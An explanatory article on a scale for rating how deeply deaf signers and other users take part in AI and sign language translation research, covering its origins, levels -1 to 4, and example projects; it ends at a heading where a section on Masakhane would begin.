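# Levels of user involvement in AI development, from data contribution to shared decision-making

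## What the scale measures and where it comes from

People who will use an AI system, or be affected by it, can take part in its development in very different ways. For example, one research team planning an app that translates between a signed and a written language might settle the app's purpose itself, then pay a deaf signer to record several hundred sentences on camera. Another team might bring a deaf signer into its first meetings to help decide whether anyone needs such an app and, if so, whether to build it for hospital appointments, train announcements or something else. Both teams could truthfully report that they involved users, but only the second gave a signer a say in the app's purpose.

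The involvement scale is a tool for telling such cases apart. Lepp, Shterionov and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Co-creation for Sign Language Processing and Machine Translation* for sign language machine translation, which is automatic translation between a signed language and a spoken or written one, or between two signed languages. The scale runs from level -1 to level 4, and a project's level depends mainly on who makes the decisions. Lepp and colleagues adapted it from a general framework in Harder, Burford and Hoover's *What Is Participation?* (2013).

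Other fields have long used terms for involvement just as loosely. Cullen and Coryn (2011) found no agreement on what "participatory" means in the evaluation of development aid. Some evaluators use the word whenever aid recipients answer a questionnaire, reasoning that people who provide data are participating, while others require more. The difference matters in practice. Davy Van Landuyt, a project manager at the European Union of the Deaf, recalls in Health Tech World's *Deaf communities co-design sign language translation app* that developers had often built sign language technology without any input from deaf people and ended up with something "no one wanted to use". Those developers would not have learned this by recording signers, however well they paid them, because nobody in a recording session asks the signer whether the product is a good idea.

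### Co-creation, participatory design and the stages of a project

Demand is growing for deaf communities to take part in sign language technology and to lead it. De Meulder, Van Landuyt and Omardeen (2024) observe in *Lessons in co-creation* that people often frame this as co-creation. Lepp and colleagues define the term fairly strictly, following Frow and colleagues, as a process that establishes and maintains a dialogue between users and developers, from the first ideas through research and prototyping to implementation. One round of interviews does not meet this definition because the dialogue ends with the interviews. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, also use "co-creation" in an unrelated sense, to mean a person and a language model producing a text together.

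Participatory design is an older tradition in which the people who will use or be affected by a system help to design it. *Guiding Principles for Participatory Design-inspired Natural Language Processing* (Caselli, Cibin and colleagues, 2021) traces its start to Scandinavia, where it was part of a trade union strategy for industrial democracy. The unions wanted workers to shape the technology they would use at work. Designers run workshops, observe people in their surroundings, play design games, and try out scenarios and prototypes. They expect that they and the participants will learn from each other.

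Lepp and colleagues distinguish participatory design from participatory research by purpose. In participatory research, users aid the research as domain experts, while in participatory design they draw on their own experience to help find solutions. Lepp and colleagues describe co-creation as also including a search for new opportunities that benefit both sides.

In practice the three overlap, and a team can adopt any of these names without giving up control over any decision. A workshop with coloured cards and prototypes looks much the same whether or not anyone acts on the results. Caselli and colleagues borrow the term "participation washing" for the use of participatory methods in projects where participants have no significant influence on the outcome.

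It also matters when in a project people take part. Lepp, Shterionov and De Sisto, in a paper for AT4SSL's *Third International Workshop on Automatic Translation for Signed and Spoken Languages* (2025), divide a machine translation project into six phases:

1. The team defines a problem and a use case and thinks of a possible solution.
2. It builds a dataset. For a signed language this usually means filming people who sign, then adding translations and annotations.
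3. Engineers design a model and train it on the dataset.
4. People, automatic measures or both assess the quality of the translations.
5. The team deploys the system.
6. It monitors and maintains the system in use.

Users of machine translation may take part in data collection and evaluation, but rarely in the other phases. A signer who records sentences does data work (phase two), and one who grades finished translations does system evaluation (phase four). A signer who attends the first meetings helps set the research direction, which means choosing the problem, use case, goals and methods. Lepp, Shterionov and De Sisto concede that model development requires expertise in computational tools that most users lack, and they suggest shorter cycles of training and validation as one way to involve users.

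### Six relationships between two groups

Harder, Burford and Hoover came to the subject from design research. Scholars in health, education, international development and environmental management were writing about participation, mostly without reading each other's work, and were often using the same word for different things. Harder and colleagues wanted a common reference for comparing their research.

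The scale describes relationships between two groups. Group A holds the power to decide, and in a research project that usually means the researchers. Group A may or may not invite group B to take part. Burford, Kissmann and colleagues first developed the levels in *Indigenous Participation in Intercultural Education* (2012), a study of schooling that drew on cases from Mexico and Tanzania. In that study, group A was conventionally trained educators and group B was indigenous community members. Harder and colleagues then restated the six relationships in general terms. Each relationship has its own decision rule, which is easier to picture in the school setting.

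- Level -1, denigration: A decides without B, sometimes against B's interests. Schools openly disparage indigenous knowledge in their curricula.
- Level 0, neglect: A decides without B and is ignorant or dismissive of B's interests. Schools simply leave indigenous knowledge out.
- Level 1, learning about: A asks for B's opinions, feels no obligation to take them into account, and makes the final decisions. Schools teach about indigenous knowledge, usually in the words of outsiders.
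- Level 2, learning from: A asks for B's opinions and considers them seriously, but still makes the final decisions. Schools stress the merits of indigenous knowledge while ranking it below their own, and community members have a limited part in decisions.
- Level 3, learning together: A and B negotiate the major issues and make most decisions jointly, for example by building consensus. The two bodies of knowledge have equal status, though everyone still knows which group is which.
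- Level 4, learning as one: A and B form a consortium whose members discuss ideas on their merits, whoever had them. Educators and community members work on shared problems and no longer think in terms of "us" and "them".

Group A decides alone at level 2 but gives up at least some of that power at level 3, a change that an outsider could probably check in a project's minutes. The differences between lower levels are harder to observe. Group A listens and then decides alone at both level 1 and level 2, which differ in how seriously it takes what it hears. Levels -1 and 0 differ in whether group A treats the other group's ways as a possible threat or as unimportant. Harder and colleagues accept this mixture and say that researchers can read the levels as indicators of attitudes, assumptions or actions as well as of power. Rating published papers requires more visible criteria, and Lepp and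 colleagues later gave most levels an entry test based on an observable fact, such as whether signers both supplied data and evaluated the system.

### Depth, breadth and scope

The six levels describe only one dimension of participation. Harder and colleagues took three dimensions from Daigneault and Jacob, who study participatory evaluation, in which people with a stake in a programme help to evaluate it. Daigneault and Jacob had set conditions for control of the evaluation process, diversity of stakeholders and extent of involvement, which Harder and colleagues renamed depth, breadth and scope. The original three headings also organise the instrument described in the National Academy of Medicine's *Participatory Evaluation Measurement Instrument*.

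The six levels measure depth, which is how much control participants have over decisions. Breadth is the diversity of the people who take part. Harder and colleagues sort these people roughly into leaders, staff, clients and the wider society, and add "boundary spanners", people who can relate to several of these groups. A project can reach great depth with very few people. If two deaf professors share every decision with a hearing team, the project has considerable depth but may still be out of touch with signers who left school early or use a regional variety.

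Scope refers to the stages of a project in which people take part. Harder and colleagues list initiation, design, implementation, reflection and communication, but do not insist on the exact boundaries. They observe that authors often begin a discussion of participation at one stage and finish it at another. People often wrongly assume that users who helped design a project also helped initiate it, or that wide participation in planning guarantees wide participation later. Harder and colleagues therefore chart each stage separately.

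One of their examples is similar to the translation app case. Marc Steen, a researcher in human-centred design, had described a project in which designers collected information from police officers for a new communications device. The officers said they had more need for something they could use in their cars, but the designers chose to ignore this. The officers took part in planning and reflection but not in initiating the project. Harder and colleagues point out that the word "user" suggests a thing to be used, and hence an agenda that somebody has already set. The argument relies rather heavily on one word, but the case is a clear example of people who could comment on a product without being able to change which product it was.

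### Arnstein's ladder and the other typologies

Harder and colleagues compared eight typologies of participation to show that their levels could be used generally. One was their own, from indigenous education. The other seven came from agricultural research, environmental assessment, international development, programme evaluation, health and social care research, community health, and public planning. All eight fitted the six levels after what they call minor adjustments.

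The most famous of these typologies comes from planning. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, wrote about urban renewal, anti-poverty work and the Model Cities programme in the United States. She had been chief adviser on citizen participation to the Model Cities administration. She distinguished an "empty ritual" of participation from real power to affect the outcome, and arranged eight rungs by how much power citizens have. On the two lowest, manipulation and therapy, officials try to "educate" or "cure" people. She called the next three, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism, meaning that citizens are included for appearance but have no power over the result. The top three are partnership, in which citizens negotiate with officials, and delegated power and citizen control, in which they hold a majority of the seats or manage the programme outright.

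Harder and colleagues put manipulation, from Arnstein's ladder, at level -1, therapy and informing at level 0, consultation at level 1, placation at level 2 and partnership at level 3. They found nothing in the ladder that matched level 4, and they left its two highest rungs off their scale. They explain that a once marginal group with full control has made a new beginning rather than reached a further level of participation, and can now decide how far to let its partners in. This is coherent, but it changes the goal of participation. Arnstein's ladder leads towards a transfer of power from officials to citizens, whereas theirs leads towards a partnership in which the division between the groups disappears. Their explanation also does not quite cover delegated power, where the two sides still work together and citizens hold most of the votes.

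The fit is also looser in the middle than the columns suggest. Arnstein classed two very different meetings as consultation. In New Haven, officials presented a proposal to a large crowd of residents and asked for a show of hands on items such as a health clinic, which one observer likened to asking who favours motherhood. In Denver, planners had assumed that poor residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. Residents replied that these shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to replace the education scheme with new credit institutions. Under the decision rules of Harder and colleagues, New Haven is level 1 at best and Denver is at least level 2. To rate a project labelled "consultation", one has to know what happened to the advice.

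Arnstein called the ladder a simplification. She said that in reality there might be 150 rungs with less sharp distinctions between them, and that neither the powerful nor the powerless form a single bloc. She also thought that officials could hire poor people at any rung, with good or bad motives.

Harder and colleagues also differ from Arnstein in tone. They offered their levels as a neutral benchmark that teams can use to choose a target suited to local conditions, and stated that higher is not always better. In user-centred design, for instance, they consider users' feedback on a finished product probably the most important contribution and earlier participation almost irrelevant. However, "denigration" and "neglect" are hardly neutral names for levels, and a team placed at either will feel criticised.

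### The adaptation to sign language translation

Hearing people have led most research on sign language technology, and Lepp and colleagues wanted such a scale because they think the field has often involved deaf people ineffectively and even unethically. They therefore applied the two abstract groups to this field. Group A is the hearing researchers, and Group B is the sign language community, other users of sign languages such as hearing children of deaf adults, and deaf and hard-of-hearing researchers.

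The last part of that assignment is awkward because it groups a deaf professor with the people who wait to be invited. Lepp and colleagues admit that it describes such researchers incorrectly, but defend it as a reflection of how the field has worked. They advise each project to define its own groups at the start and adjust them as the work goes on. A project with deaf leadership needs to follow that advice, because the default roles would misdescribe it from the first day.

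Their other starting point was Caselli and colleagues' call for NLP researchers to move from "language as data" to "language as people". Caselli and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of papers in the field, for the term "community" and found 100 papers. Only nine engaged to some degree with a community of speakers, and in none did the speakers take an active and direct part in designing the technology. A search for one word will have missed projects that describe their partners differently, but the result still suggests that researchers seldom treated speakers as anything but a source of text.

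They responded with nine principles. The first three describe how participatory designers work: design involves both consensus and conflict, it is disordered and never quite finished, and a community may form only during a project. The next three concern language tools: data and communities are not separate; involving a community is different from scraping text off the web, and requires respect, equity and reciprocity; and developers should never stop designing, so that people can adapt a tool after delivery.

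The final three principles are for researchers. Text is a means and not an end, so a system should serve people's needs instead of imitating their speech. The line between consent and intrusion is thin, and researchers must accept that a community may refuse to collaborate. They must also reconcile their research goals with those of funders and with the social and political situation. Caselli and colleagues drew these principles from their own experience, mainly in Europe, and from two invented scenarios. In one, a researcher brings the language model GPT-3 to a village radio station in Romania. The model cannot write the villagers' Ukrainian dialect, and its output contains prejudice against them.

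The principles are advice on conduct and include no grades, so they can't be used alone to judge whether one project involved its users more than another. Lepp and colleagues matched them to the levels of Harder and colleagues, but left the principle on funding and politics out of the scale. They also split the levels at both ends of the scale. Level -1 now has two parts, depending on whether a project's results affect signers directly. Level 4 has three, to record whether a partnership lasts and whether everyone in it grows professionally and socially.

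They were less neutral than their predecessors about which level a project should aim for. They write that a low level does not by itself cast doubt on the soundness of the research, but their guidelines are meant to bring projects to level 4.

| Level | Original framework (2013) | Involvement scale (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| -1 | Denigration | -1a: Denigration, direct impact; -1b: Denigration, indirect impact |
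| 0 | Neglect | Neglect |
| 1 | Learning about | Learning about |
| 2 | Learning from | Learning from |
| 3 | Learning together | Learning together |
| 4 | Learning as one | 4a: Learning as one; 4b: Growing as one; 4c: Working as one |

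## Levels -1 to 1: no involvement, data work and system evaluation

Hearing researchers make all the decisions at the three lowest levels of the involvement scale. Signers are not involved at level -1, do data work at level 0, and do data work and evaluate the system at level 1.

Lepp and colleagues pair the definition of each level with an entry test, which they applied to published papers.

| Level | Definition | Entry test |
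|---|---|---|
| -1a | Hearing researchers decide without the sign language community and against its interests. The output affects the community directly. | No signers take part, or the participants do not represent them, and the work has a direct impact. |
| -1b | Hearing researchers decide without the community, against its interests or unaware of them. The output has no direct impact. | No signers take part. Typically the paper only develops or compares models. |
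| 0 | Hearing researchers decide without the community and ignore or dismiss its interests. | Signers only collect, record or annotate data. Nobody on the research team signs. |
| 1 | Hearing researchers ask for opinions, need not act on them, and make the final decisions. | Deaf signers help create the data and also assess the system, but have no part in developing it. |

Lepp and colleagues contradict their own entry tests once, when they match the scale to the principles of Caselli and colleagues. There they assign level 2 to projects in which signers only provide data, and write that the community generates no data at levels -1 to 1. Their ratings of actual papers follow the entry tests, so the tests are the better guide to the levels.

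A label such as "denigration" describes a relationship, not the quality of the research or the researchers' intentions. A team that improves a translation model using someone else's recordings may do careful work and mean well, but the project still belongs at level -1b if no signer had any part in it. Lepp and colleagues also criticise the research itself in a few papers, and some of those criticisms are more convincing than others.

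### Level -1: no signers take part

At level -1, signers have no task in the project and no influence on it. Lepp and colleagues split the level in two because the consequences vary. Their example of -1a is the translation glove, which deaf people are supposed to wear but signing communities have not accepted. Their example of -1b is a new method for recognising signs, which engineers might later build into a translation system but which deaf people do not use directly.

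The boundary between the two is not very clear. Lepp and colleagues say in one passage that work can have a big direct impact by being part of a larger project, but in another they place such work at -1b. This ambiguity matters most for datasets, which nobody uses in daily life but many later systems depend on.

Nearly all the papers at level -1 are -1b. Typically, a team takes an existing dataset, changes the model and reports a better score. One such paper, from 2020, introduced the Sign Language Transformers model, and the only signers connected with it were the nine already in the dataset. Recruiting many people does not help if they are not the intended users. A 2009 project on translating speech into signing for deaf Malaysians involved 100 participants, including children and older people, but none of them was deaf.

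#### DeepASL: signing by beginners

DeepASL, a system for translating American Sign Language (ASL) into English, is an example of level -1a. Fang, Co and Zhang (2017) used an infrared sensor to track the joints of the fingers, palms and forearms, and trained a neural network on the movements. Everyone they recorded could hear, although they clearly had deaf users in mind. They wrote that the technology could "fundamentally change deaf people's lives", imagined a wearable translator with augmented reality glasses, and built two prototype applications.

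Eleven people aged 20 to 33 learned the necessary signs from online videos in a three-hour session. They then produced 7,306 samples covering 56 common words and 100 sentences. Fang and colleagues explain that their ethics board allowed them to recruit only people with normal hearing. This is a good reason not to read "denigration" as a description of their motives. The restriction does not explain why they used beginners, however, since interpreters and many children of deaf adults can hear and sign fluently.

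Lepp and colleagues object to the assumption that a three-hour tutorial is enough to learn a language. Their objection is slightly unfair, because the tutorial covered only the signs in the experiment. The evaluation is a more serious problem. Fang and colleagues trained the model on ten participants and tested it on the eleventh, repeating this for each participant. The model recognised 94.5% of the words on average, and between 90.6% and 98.4% for each person. They took this narrow range as evidence that the model works across users. However, all eleven people had learned from the same tutorial, so the result mainly shows that the model can recognise another beginner who took it. The experiment gives no figure for people who use ASL every day. Even among the beginners, the word error rate for sentences was 8.2% when the sentence was new to the model and 16.1% when the person was new.

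The sentences also have problems. Fang and colleagues generated them from a template with four slots (subject, predicate, attributive and object) and four possible words for each. They picked 100 of the 256 combinations that seemed meaningful, such as "I need more food" and "Who want cold drink". The template follows English word order, so the participants may have been producing ASL words in English sentences.

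The sensor captured only the hands and forearms, so it also missed the face, which can carry part of the meaning in a signed language. In Catalan Sign Language, for example, a signer can express "heavy rain" by signing "rain" with a fast movement and puffed, tense cheeks (Massó and Badia, 2010, *Dealing with Sign Language Morphemes in Statistical Machine Translation*). A deaf signer involved in planning would probably have pointed out the problem before Fang and colleagues chose the sensor.

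#### RWTH-PHOENIX-Weather: signing by interpreters

Lepp and colleagues also place the RWTH-PHOENIX-Weather corpus at level -1a, although its signing is of a very different quality. A corpus is a collection of language prepared for study or for training a system. *RWTH-PHOENIX-Weather* (Forster, Schmidt and colleagues, 2012) presents a large-vocabulary video corpus of German Sign Language, made from weather forecasts on public television. *Extensions of the Sign Language Recognition and Translation Corpus RWTH-PHOENIX-Weather* (2014) describes a version three times as large, in which interpreters signed the forecasts while the presenters were speaking.

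Lepp and colleagues object to the recordings because the interpreters were hearing and their signing followed German text, although professional interpreters sign far better than people who have had three hours of lessons. They argue that deaf interpreters should have made the recordings. They also count the impact as direct, since many other researchers have built systems on the corpus and those systems have its weaknesses too. Oddly, they rate the 2014 extension -1b, although it uses the same kind of broadcast.

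Translated signing differs from original signing in ways that affect a machine translation system. Lepp, Shterionov and De Sisto (2025), in *User Involvement in the Research and Development Life Cycle of Sign Language*, cite research indicating that systems that learn from translated signing may produce less natural translations, and that non-native signers' first language influences how they sign. Both effects are likely in a live broadcast, where an interpreter has little time to reorganise a German sentence before the next one.

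This can also make a system look better than it is. If the signing stays close to the German, a model can translate it back into German fairly easily. The same model might do much worse with a deaf person describing yesterday's storm to a friend. A test set from the same broadcasts cannot reveal this because it contains the same kind of signing.

### Level 0: signers do data work

At level 0, signers take part in the project, but only to supply or prepare material. They may record sentences, translate texts or annotate videos. They do not choose the problem, the use case or the model, and nobody asks them whether the finished system works. Lepp and colleagues also place tokenism at this level.

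#### Fourteen signers who copied an expert

In *Neural Sign Language Translation based on Human Keypoint Estimation*, Ko, Kim and colleagues (2018) wanted to translate Korean Sign Language in emergencies, when, they pointed out, communication barriers make deaf people more vulnerable. They chose 419 words and 105 sentences, such as "The house is on fire" and "My friend is not breathing".

For each of these 524 items, they first recorded a guide video with an expert signer "to remove the possible ambiguity of signs". Fourteen deaf signers watched the guide videos and then recorded every item themselves, with one camera in front and one at the side. This produced 1,048 videos per signer and 14,672 in total. Sign language experts helped annotate these videos.

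Ko and colleagues used fourteen signers to capture individual differences. The guide videos partly worked against this. The recordings show different bodies and ways of moving, but one expert chose the signs and their order, so the signers had very little influence even over their own sentences. If a signer from another region would have expressed "Gas is leaking" differently, the dataset does not contain that version.

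The results suggest that differences between signers matter a lot. Ko and colleagues trained the model on ten signers and kept the other four for the final test. Translation accuracy was 93.28% on new videos of people in the training data but 55.28% on videos of the other four, even though they had copied the same guide videos as everyone else. A deaf person in a real emergency will not have seen the guide videos and may sign one-handed or in a panic, so accuracy would probably be lower still.

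#### One signer who translated the weather

Massó and Badia worked in the other direction, from written Catalan to Catalan Sign Language. No suitable corpus existed, so they took texts from the website of the Catalan weather service and had one native deaf signer translate them. The resulting corpus had only 153 sentences for training and 46 for testing.

This signer had more freedom than the fourteen in Korea, because a translator decides how to express each sentence. But Lepp and colleagues object that the signing began as written text, that one person cannot represent the variation in a language, and that Massó and Badia do not mention whether the translator was familiar with weather reports. No deaf signers evaluated the output, which Massó and Badia regretted.

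The missing evaluation affected their main result. They compared two ways of writing down signs for the computer. The first attached information about the mouth and the movement to the sign, so that "heavy rain" was a single unit. The second listed the sign, the mouth and the movement as separate units. They scored the translations with BLEU and NIST, two automatic measures that compare a system's output with a reference translation. For the more successful versions of the system, separate units scored higher on BLEU and single units scored higher on NIST.

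Massó and Badia then graded the translations themselves on a scale from 1 to 5. All versions had correctly translated 27 of the 46 test sentences, which were short and had also appeared in the training data, so Massó and Badia concentrated on the other 19. They recommended using single units, which did better on these sentences. They may well be right, but no native signer helped judge which output was better Catalan Sign Language, even though two or three deaf evaluators could have graded 19 sentences in an afternoon.

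#### Whose signing the data contain

A single signer can also be unrepresentative of a community. Lepp, Shterionov and De Sisto note that there are regional dialects and signs particular to one village or family, but that most systems handle only a standardised form of the language. They also quote Marshall and Sáfár (2002), who put the share of deaf people with deaf parents at only 5 to 10%. Researchers usually look, with good reason, for native signers from such families, but most of the eventual users will have learned to sign in some other way.

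Researchers can collect better data without involving users at a higher level. Two projects on Myanmar Sign Language recorded 30 and 22 people. The participants were sign language trainers and deaf people, and they used different dialects. Another team built a corpus of Argentinian Sign Language from the YouTube videos of a news channel created by deaf people and their relatives. Its 103 deaf signers were presenting news to a signing audience, so their signing is likely to be much closer to everyday use than a translated weather report. Lepp and colleagues rate all three papers at level 0. The variety of signers improved the data, but the signers had no say in what the researchers did with the recordings.

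Signers who only do data work can also notice practical problems that engineers miss. Lepp, Shterionov and De Sisto cite a 2020 study of motion capture, in which cameras track markers on a person's body. Some aspects of the set-up made signers uncomfortable, so the researchers proposed lighter markers, which would require many more cameras. The person wearing the markers is the first to notice such discomfort, which could easily change how they sign.

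#### Applying the test to other data projects

The entry test also works for projects that Lepp and colleagues did not rate. *PSL SignBank* describes a machine-readable dictionary of Pakistan Sign Language in which each entry combines an English word, an Urdu translation, a written notation of the sign, a video and an animation. Deaf participants from several institutions made the recordings. Three sign language experts and two interpreters then checked the shape, movement and location of the hands.

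Checking a recording is still data work, because the recording goes into the system. Based on these tasks alone, the dictionary belongs at level 0. It would qualify for level 1 if deaf people also judged the animated signing the system produces.

The same levels apply to speech and text, with "speaker" or "writer" in place of "signer". If a company pays 200 speakers of a minority language to read sentences aloud into a phone, and nobody on its research team speaks the language, the project is at level 0, however many hours of speech it collects. It moves to level 1 if some of the speakers later grade the speech recogniser's transcripts. The technical risks are also similar. If the company translated its sentences from English, it will have recorded people reading translations, which is a poor substitute for recording their conversations.

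### Level 1: signers also evaluate the system

In the papers that Lepp and colleagues rated at level 1, deaf people mostly gave their opinions by grading a finished system or answering survey questions about it. They could therefore affect the published score, but had no part in choosing the use case, the method or the kind of output.

Having signers evaluate a system is still an improvement. Automatic measures can give conflicting results, as they did for Massó and Badia, and hearing researchers may not notice an error that makes a sentence incomprehensible. One group that built a system for Greek Sign Language without deaf evaluators acknowledged that a proper evaluation should measure how well deaf people understand the animated signing.

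#### Small groups of evaluators

One level 1 project translates English into Pakistan Sign Language, shown by an animated avatar. Lepp and colleagues report that interpreters and three deaf people helped to translate and record the sentences, and that deaf people evaluated the output. They did not find the number of evaluators, but their notes suggest that the three deaf people who helped with the recordings were among them.

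If the same signers worked on the data and evaluated the system, the evaluation was not very independent. People who helped decide how a sentence should look in Pakistan Sign Language will probably understand a system that learned from their decisions. A signer from another city or with different schooling might not. A project passes the entry test if signers took part in both stages, even if they were the same signers.

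A second example is Luqman's doctoral thesis, *Arabic Sign Language Machine Translation* (2018), which describes a system that uses hand-written rules to translate Arabic text into signing. Two experts in Arabic Sign Language translated 600 sentences about health, and the system translated 82% of the Arabic sentences accurately. Lepp and colleagues rated a journal paper about this work. They describe the two translators as native signers and report that one deaf person and one expert translator did the evaluation.

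With only one deaf evaluator, we can't know whether other deaf people would have agreed. Misunderstandings about health can also do harm, so it would have been useful to know which of the remaining sentences were merely clumsy and which were dangerously wrong. Luqman also compiled a separate database of about 100,000 recordings of signs, but they come from only four people, each of whom repeated 502 signs 50 times.

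Other projects at this level used somewhat larger groups. For a Taiwanese system, ten native signers and ten hearing people with years of signing experience evaluated the translated sentences. Spanish researchers developing a speech-to-sign translation system invited ten deaf signers to a two-day test. The researchers explained the project on the first day, and the signers tried the system in six realistic scenarios on the second. People who use a system for a purpose can notice problems that grading single sentences cannot reveal, such as a delay that makes conversation awkward.

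#### Comments that arrive after the design is fixed

Evaluation comes late in a project, when some problems are much easier to fix than others. The Pakistani system's developers, for example, studied the grammar of the sign language, turned it into formal rules, and sent the translated words to an external service that animated the avatar. They found that the system worked well on simple sentences but poorly on compound and complex ones.

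An evaluator who notices a wrong sign can ask for a correction to the dictionary, which may take a few minutes. If the word order is wrong in long sentences, the developers have to extend their grammar. If the avatar's face is hard to read, they may depend on the external service to change it. If the evaluator would have preferred a tool that translates from signing into English, to talk to a doctor, the developers would have to start a different project.

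Researchers at level 1 can still choose to act on users' comments, and may do so if they plan a second version. But the budget is often nearly gone by the time of the evaluation, and the easiest response is to list the comments under "future work". López-Ludeña and colleagues, for example, had two experts in Spanish Sign Language translate each sentence separately, and when the two disagreed, a committee of four people, including two deaf experts, decided between the versions. Despite this care with the translations, they acknowledged at the end that deaf people still needed to evaluate how the avatar performed the signs.

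## Levels 2 to 4: advice from user organisations, joint decisions and equal partnership

The upper levels of the involvement scale are advice from an organisation of deaf people (level 2), joint decisions (level 3) and a single team of signers and researchers (level 4).

Lepp and colleagues placed two of the 111 papers they classified at level 2 and none above it, so they could not try out their tests for the highest levels on real cases. This may be why those tests are very short and why the three parts of level 4 share a single test.

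| Level | Definition | Entry test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Hearing researchers ask for opinions and consider them seriously, but make the final decisions. Deaf and hard-of-hearing researchers evaluate the work but have no place in the process. | Everything level 1 requires, and national associations of the deaf also take part. |
| 3 | Hearing, hard-of-hearing and deaf researchers negotiate the major issues with users and make most decisions jointly. | Signers take part in decisions, and the parties reach agreement by discussion. |
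| 4a | Researchers and community members build a consortium together and exchange knowledge, for example in seminars. | A balanced team of signers and non-signers. |
| 4b | All of them work as equals across the research cycle and have chances to grow, but users do not carry out every step, or the group does not reflect the community's variety. | As for 4a. |
| 4c | All of them agree fully on how to work, share equally in depth, breadth and scope, and treat the design as a continuous process. | As for 4a. |

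### Level 2: an association of deaf people gives advice

Lepp and colleagues reason that national associations of the deaf know their communities well, so they can guide researchers and help them communicate with signers. An association is also freer to object than most individual participants are. A signer paid to grade sentences has little reason to call the whole project a mistake, whereas an association answers to its members and will still exist after the grant runs out.

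However, the entry test is weaker than the definition, because it establishes only that an association took part, not that anyone took its advice seriously. A lenient rater might accept a project in which an association signed a letter of support for a grant application and then heard nothing for three years, while a strict one would reject a team that worked closely with deaf academics but never contacted an association. Lepp and colleagues seem to have been lenient, because the other paper at this level, by Morrissey and Way (2007), involved a Centre for Deaf Studies.

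Deaf researchers also have a strangely small role in the definition, because they evaluate the work from outside. A project in which a deaf computer scientist trains the model therefore does not really fit level 2, even if hearing colleagues make all the decisions.

#### A paper that asks whether anyone needs the technology

The clearer of the two level 2 ratings went to *Is There Any Hope for Developing Automated Translation Technology for Sign Languages?* (Jantunen, Rousi and colleagues, 2021), a discussion paper. The team built no system, so signers had no data work to do and no output to evaluate, and the paper cannot meet the requirements of level 1, let alone level 2. The Finnish and Kosovar associations of the deaf and a Spanish foundation, Fundación CNSE, appear only in the acknowledgements, which credit their representatives with a "crucial role" but do not describe it. Lepp and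 colleagues also mention the paper's section on co-engineering and deaf culture, but that section only recommends participation.

The paper is still a good example of what advisers can contribute when the research direction is open to discussion. Jantunen and colleagues ask whether anyone needs automatic translation. They imagine an international conference of deaf linguists, where participants from different countries would understand each other through International Sign, which draws on gesture, pointing and acting out. Only the non-signers would need interpreters. In everyday life, a signer and a non-signer can often type messages to each other on a phone. Jantunen and colleagues expect human interpreters to remain the best choice for doctors' appointments for years to come.

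They see a better case for automatic subtitles on signed videos. European rules require web content to be accessible to everyone, and software can already caption speech, but people who don't know a sign language cannot follow a signed video without subtitles.

Jantunen and colleagues also explain why engineers need to know about deaf culture. They cite a study of deaf Australians, who get each other's attention with a light touch on the arm or a wave, and stop signing when the other person looks away. A camera-based system therefore has to distinguish signing from waiting and attention-seeking. Many signs are also hard to look up in a dictionary. In corpora of Western sign languages, about 30% of signs depict something instead of naming it, and a cylinder shape might mean a snowman in one story and a pile of rocks in another. Jantunen and colleagues conclude that the design team should preferably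 include members of the deaf community.

Their 2021 claim that automatic translation between signed and spoken languages was not possible is out of date. *Machine Translation for Sign Languages* (2026) describes systems that translate signing into text and text into signing, although the reported gains often depend on particular datasets, subjects and recording conditions. Researchers were also developing translation between Finnish and Finnish Sign Language by 2024, according to Humak's *Machine translation in support of sign language interpretation and linguistic accessibility*. The questions about need are still worth asking, because better technology does not settle which of these systems deaf people would want.

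### Level 3: the two sides have to agree

At level 3, the researchers can no longer decide major issues alone. Suppose a team proposes a translation app for hospitals, and the signers object that hospitals would use it as an excuse to stop paying interpreters. Researchers at level 2 may consider this objection and still build the app. At level 3, they must first reach an agreement with the signers, perhaps by limiting the app to signs in the waiting room or by choosing another project.

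The phrase "most decisions" in the definition allows some division of labour. Harder and colleagues likewise expect the two groups' ways of thinking to suit different domains at this level. Engineers could therefore choose the type of neural network, and signers could choose the signs, as long as the two groups settled the important questions together.

Joint decisions are hard to verify from a published paper. Almost any team can write that it "discussed all decisions with the community", and records of unanimous meetings might only mean that nobody felt able to object. A decision that went against the researchers' wishes is better evidence. If nobody can name one from a three-year project, the signers were probably advising rather than sharing in the decisions.

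### Level 4: three kinds of equal partnership

In dividing level 4, Lepp and colleagues added a dimension they call growth, the long-term effect of a partnership on the people in it.

At level 4a, "learning as one", the partners work together from the beginning and teach each other about their fields. Lepp and colleagues acknowledge that this level does not specify how much power each partner has or how diverse the users are, and that knowledge may flow in only one direction. For example, the hearing researchers might learn a great deal about deaf culture while the deaf members learn nothing about machine learning.

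At level 4b, "growing as one", the partners have equal standing, and the project gives them opportunities to advance professionally and socially. However, users may still be absent from some of the practical work, or the group may not represent the whole community. Level 4c, "working as one", has neither limitation.

Level 3 requires most decisions to be joint. Lepp and colleagues do not specify how power is distributed in their description of level 4a, though they state elsewhere that all three parts of level 4 assume equal positions. Level 4a is best read as including everything in level 3. Otherwise, a hearing team that made every decision itself but held a good series of seminars could receive a higher rating than a team that shared its decisions.

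The shared entry test cannot separate the three parts, but an observer could look for different evidence of each:

- For 4a, the programme of seminars or training sessions shows who taught whom. Deaf members should appear among both the teachers and the learners.
- For 4b, contracts, budgets and author lists show whether the partners had equal standing. It also helps to know what the deaf members had gained by the end, such as a qualification, a permanent job or a grant of their own. Lepp and colleagues expect clear ethical practices to be in place at 4b, while partners at 4a are still working them out.
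- For 4c, a chart of the project's stages should show signers and non-signers at every one, including model development. The signers should vary in age, region and education, and the team should still be changing the design in response to them after release.

Few projects could satisfy 4c, because it requires people who can both sign and develop models. Vandendriessche, Brosens and colleagues, whose dictionary project is discussed below, note that deaf researchers with the relevant technical training are scarce in much of Europe.

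Harder and colleagues suggest that observers also examine what the partnership produced. At levels 1 and 2, the product will mainly contain the contributions of the more powerful partner. At level 4, it contains full contributions from both, which may be impossible to separate. Their example comes from a project in which civil society organisations evaluated their own work. After a reforestation campaign, young participants painted their feelings on each other's hands, and the evaluators measured the campaign's emotional effect by recording the words the participants used to describe the paintings. The researchers knew too little about the organisation to invent such a measure, and the organisation's leaders knew too little about evaluation.

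Harder and colleagues rated participation by one organisation in the project at only level 1. Its leaders, like those of the other organisations, helped to initiate the project, but only a few of its staff took part in the later work, by filling in written questionnaires.

The 111 papers contain no examples of levels 3 and 4, so the best way to test these criteria is on projects from elsewhere. Of the three projects below, one concerns a signed language and two concern written and spoken languages, where speakers take the place of signers.

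### Masakhane: translation for African languages

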